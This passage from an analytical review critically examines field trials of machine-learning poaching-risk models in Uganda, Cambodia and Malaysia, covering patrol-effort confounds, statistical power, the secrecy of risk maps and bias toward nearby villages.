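Xu and colleagues report four more trials, two in Murchison Falls and two in Srepok, each with areas grouped as high, medium or low risk. All the areas had little past patrolling, and the rangers again did not know the risk groups. The Murchison Falls trials used areas two kilometres square and forecasts from iWare-E with decision trees. The Srepok trials used areas three kilometres square and forecasts from iWare-E with Gaussian processes.

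The table counts each cell with poaching once, however many snares rangers found there. The rates per kilometre are recalculated from the published finds and distances.

| Trial | Risk group | Km walked or driven | Cells with finds | Share of searched cells | Finds per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 71.6 | 6 | 33% | 0.084 |
| | Medium | 31.9 | 5 | 24% | 0.157 |
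| | Low | 12.6 | 2 | 20% | 0.159 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 197.4 | 17 | 47% | 0.086 |
| | Medium | 83.4 | 7 | 21% | 0.084 |
| | Low | 45.1 | 1 | 8% | 0.022 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 103.8 | 14 | 33% | 0.135 |
| | Medium | 111.4 | 5 | 13% | 0.045 |
| | Low | 84.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | High | 71.5 | 7 | 32% | 0.098 |
| | Medium | 69.6 | 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
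| | Low | 89.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The share of cells with finds followed the risk ranking in every trial. But in the first Murchison Falls trial, rangers made almost twice as many finds per kilometre in low-risk cells as in high-risk ones. They had walked about 4 km in each high-risk cell and only 1.3 km in each low-risk cell, so the higher share of high-risk cells with finds could be due to more searching.

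Finds per kilometre slightly understate the rate for the high-risk group, because each cell counts only once and the fourth kilometre in a cell therefore adds less than the first. To allow for this, we can assume that every kilometre in a group has the same independent chance of producing a find. In the first trial that chance is about 10% for high-risk cells and 16% for the other two groups, so the reversal remains. In the second it is 11%, 9% and 2%, in the predicted order.

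The reversal is also weak evidence, because it depends on two finds in 12.6 km. With one fewer find, the low-risk rate would have been 0.079, just below the high-risk rate. The Murchison Falls results suggest that the model could pick out some quiet places by the second trial, but that the patrols were too uneven to show how well it separated high from medium risk.

Xu and colleagues interpret the extra effort in high-risk cells as a sign that the rangers' intuition agreed with the model. That is plausible, though it also suggests that the rangers already knew some of what the model predicted. Alternatively, rangers who find a snare may stay to look for more, so that finds increase effort as well as effort increasing finds. The only way to prevent this is to fix the length of each search in advance.

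In Srepok, effort was similar across the three groups and the ranking held by both measures. Rangers patrolled about 173 km in the low-risk cells and found nothing. This trial is the best field evidence for any of these models, but each group contained only five blocks, and snares tend to cluster, so the cells within a block are not independent tests. The blocks also came from the top, middle and bottom fifths of the ranking, whereas rangers with time for only a few areas need the model to rank places within the top fifth, which is harder.

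Rangers at Srepok removed about a thousand snares in the first month of the test, compared with two or three hundred in a normal month. They found poaching in 32 cells that month, but the test blocks had only 19 cells with finds over two months. Unless Xu and colleagues counted the cells differently, at least 13 of the 32 were outside the test blocks, so the forecast can't be credited with all the snares removed.

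None of these trials compared a trained model with a map of past finds or with areas the rangers chose themselves. They also tested forecasts rather than patrol plans, so they do not show whether model-based patrols save more animals.

### Pilots of generative models

Kong and colleagues were still planning field trials of WildFlow when they introduced it in August 2025. They intended to run pilots in Murchison Falls with the Uganda Wildlife Authority and in Cross River National Park with Nigeria's National Park Service. The pilots would follow Xu and colleagues' design, in which rangers visit rarely patrolled areas from three risk groups without knowing which group each area is in. Kong and colleagues also planned to keep patrol effort similar across the groups, which would avoid the main problem of the earlier Murchison Falls trials. If the results were conclusive, they would build WildFlow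 into SMART.

This design can show whether WildFlow separates risky places from safe ones, but not whether a generative model does so better than logistic regression. To compare them, the pilot would need a second set of areas chosen by logistic regression, and the difference between two fairly good models is likely to be small. If rangers found poaching in 20% of the cells chosen by WildFlow and 15% of those chosen by logistic regression, the pilot would need about 900 independent cells for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No risk group in the earlier trials had more than 42 cells.

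Comparing the two models would take less patrol effort if rangers searched only the cells where the models disagree. Searching a cell that both models put in their top group does not help show which is better. Kong and colleagues could fix the models in advance, list the cells that each model rates as high-risk and the other does not, and have rangers search a random sample from each list for the same length of time.

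The planned outcome, snares per kilometre, is also easy to distort, because a single cache of ten snares would count as much as ten cells with one snare each. Counting the number of cells with finds as well would guard against that.

### A patrol search without a trained model

Pickles describes a two-stage search framework for the Kenyir Core Area in Malaysia that uses no trained model. Rangers first walk a network of routes that follow the terrain poachers use, giving priority to routes that nobody has patrolled for a long time. At this stage they look only for signs that a poaching team is in the forest. If they find any, they search a smaller area along planned lines until they locate the camp.

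With the same number of teams, the share of incursions that rangers detected rose from 16% to 50%, and their success in pinpointing the camp rose from 20% to 56%. If the camp figures cover only detected incursions, the share of all incursions in which rangers found the camp rose from about 3% to 28%.

These outcomes are closer to what a park manager wants than a ranking of cells, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a blind trial. Much else also changed in the forest over the decade. A WCS summary of the wider programme describes camera traps, intelligence about active incursions, civilian scout teams and a special unit for deep forest. Any of these could have helped rangers detect more incursions.

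Lam, Phung and colleagues, in *Using a crime prevention framework to evaluate tiger counter-poaching*, found that incursions fell by 40%, with none during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the number of snares per incursion rose. Fewer incursions can raise the detection rate even if teams search no better. If teams can follow up only three incursions a year, they detect 30% of incursions when there are ten and 50% when there are six. Larger snare lines are also easier to find.

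The percentages also depend on a count of the incursions that rangers missed, which presumably comes from old camps and other evidence found later. If some incursions were never discovered, the true detection rates were lower than reported in both periods.

Even so, the rise in detection is large, and a park could copy the method without many records or a programmer. Pickles and Lam, who helped develop it, had already worked with Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) on a patrol planner based on game theory. A park could also combine the Kenyir method with a trained model, using the forecast to help choose the routes and the time since the last patrol to help decide which to walk next. To test whether the forecast adds anything, a park could use the Kenyir method everywhere and add a forecast in a random half of its sectors.

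### Keeping forecasts from poachers

A map of predicted risk could help poachers as well as rangers. Kong and colleagues left such maps out of their paper for security reasons. Gholami printed the 27 areas in her trial but not their risk groups, to avoid helping ivory poachers. Kar and colleagues could not show an example of their decision trees because of a confidentiality agreement. Xu and colleagues, however, printed maps of predicted risk in Murchison Falls for early 2017 and a map of the test blocks in Srepok, coloured by risk group.

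In the small park with three cells, leaking the daily patrol schedule doubles a poacher's expected gain, while leaking only the odds doesn't change it. Rangers guard A two days in three and B one day in three, and a poacher who knows these odds expects to gain 2 a day. A poacher who learns each morning where the rangers are going can set snares in B when they guard A and in A when they guard B, for an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4 a day.

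A risk map is harmless in this sense only if rangers randomise where they patrol. If they always go to the ten top-ranked cells, anyone with the map knows where they will be. A map of past patrol effort or of the model's uncertainty may be even more dangerous, because it shows where rangers rarely go.

Secrecy makes a model harder to check, because outsiders who never see a forecast cannot tell whether it merely repeats the locations of patrol posts. Parks could share the records with a few independent researchers under an agreement, and publish calibration tables and scores, which reveal no locations. They could also release maps several years late, though an old map might still help poachers if it reflects lasting features such as waterholes.

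### Effects on local people

People who live beside a park may meet more rangers because a model has rated the land nearby as high-risk. Suppose that people set snares in 30% of the cells next to each of two villages, and that rangers walk 4 km in each cell near the first village and 1 km in each cell near the second. If a 2 km search has a 20% chance of detecting the snares in a cell, rangers find snares in 10.8% of cells near the first village and 3.2% near the second. A model that ignores patrol effort will rate the land around the first village as more than three times as risky as the land around the second. Rangers then patrol there more and find more snares, and people near the first village face more searches and arrests for the same behaviour.

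Correcting for missed detections reduces this bias only if the estimated detection rate is accurate. Random patrols are again the best check, and they also spread the burden of enforcement more evenly.

The choice of label also matters. Kar and colleagues trained INTERCEPT on signs of illegal human activity and counted litter and campfire ashes among the successes of their trial. Such signs may come from a poacher or somebody who crossed the park to visit relatives or collect firewood. Gholami counted only snares in her trial and left out cattle grazing, which makes the result easier to interpret and makes it less likely that armed rangers will be sent after herders. A park that wants to stop commercial poaching should train on signs of commercial poaching, even if that leaves fewer records.

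A high forecast for a cell is a reason to look for snares there, but it is not evidence against a person walking through. Kong and colleagues plan workshops for rangers and regular audits for bias, which could cover this point, but they do not mention plans to consult the people who live around the parks.

A field trial could measure these effects at little extra cost. In each area, rangers could record every stop, search, arrest and complaint, along with the snares they find, and the park could discuss the totals with village leaders without showing them the risk map. If high-risk areas had many more stops but hardly more snares per kilometre, the park would have good reason to stop using the model there.
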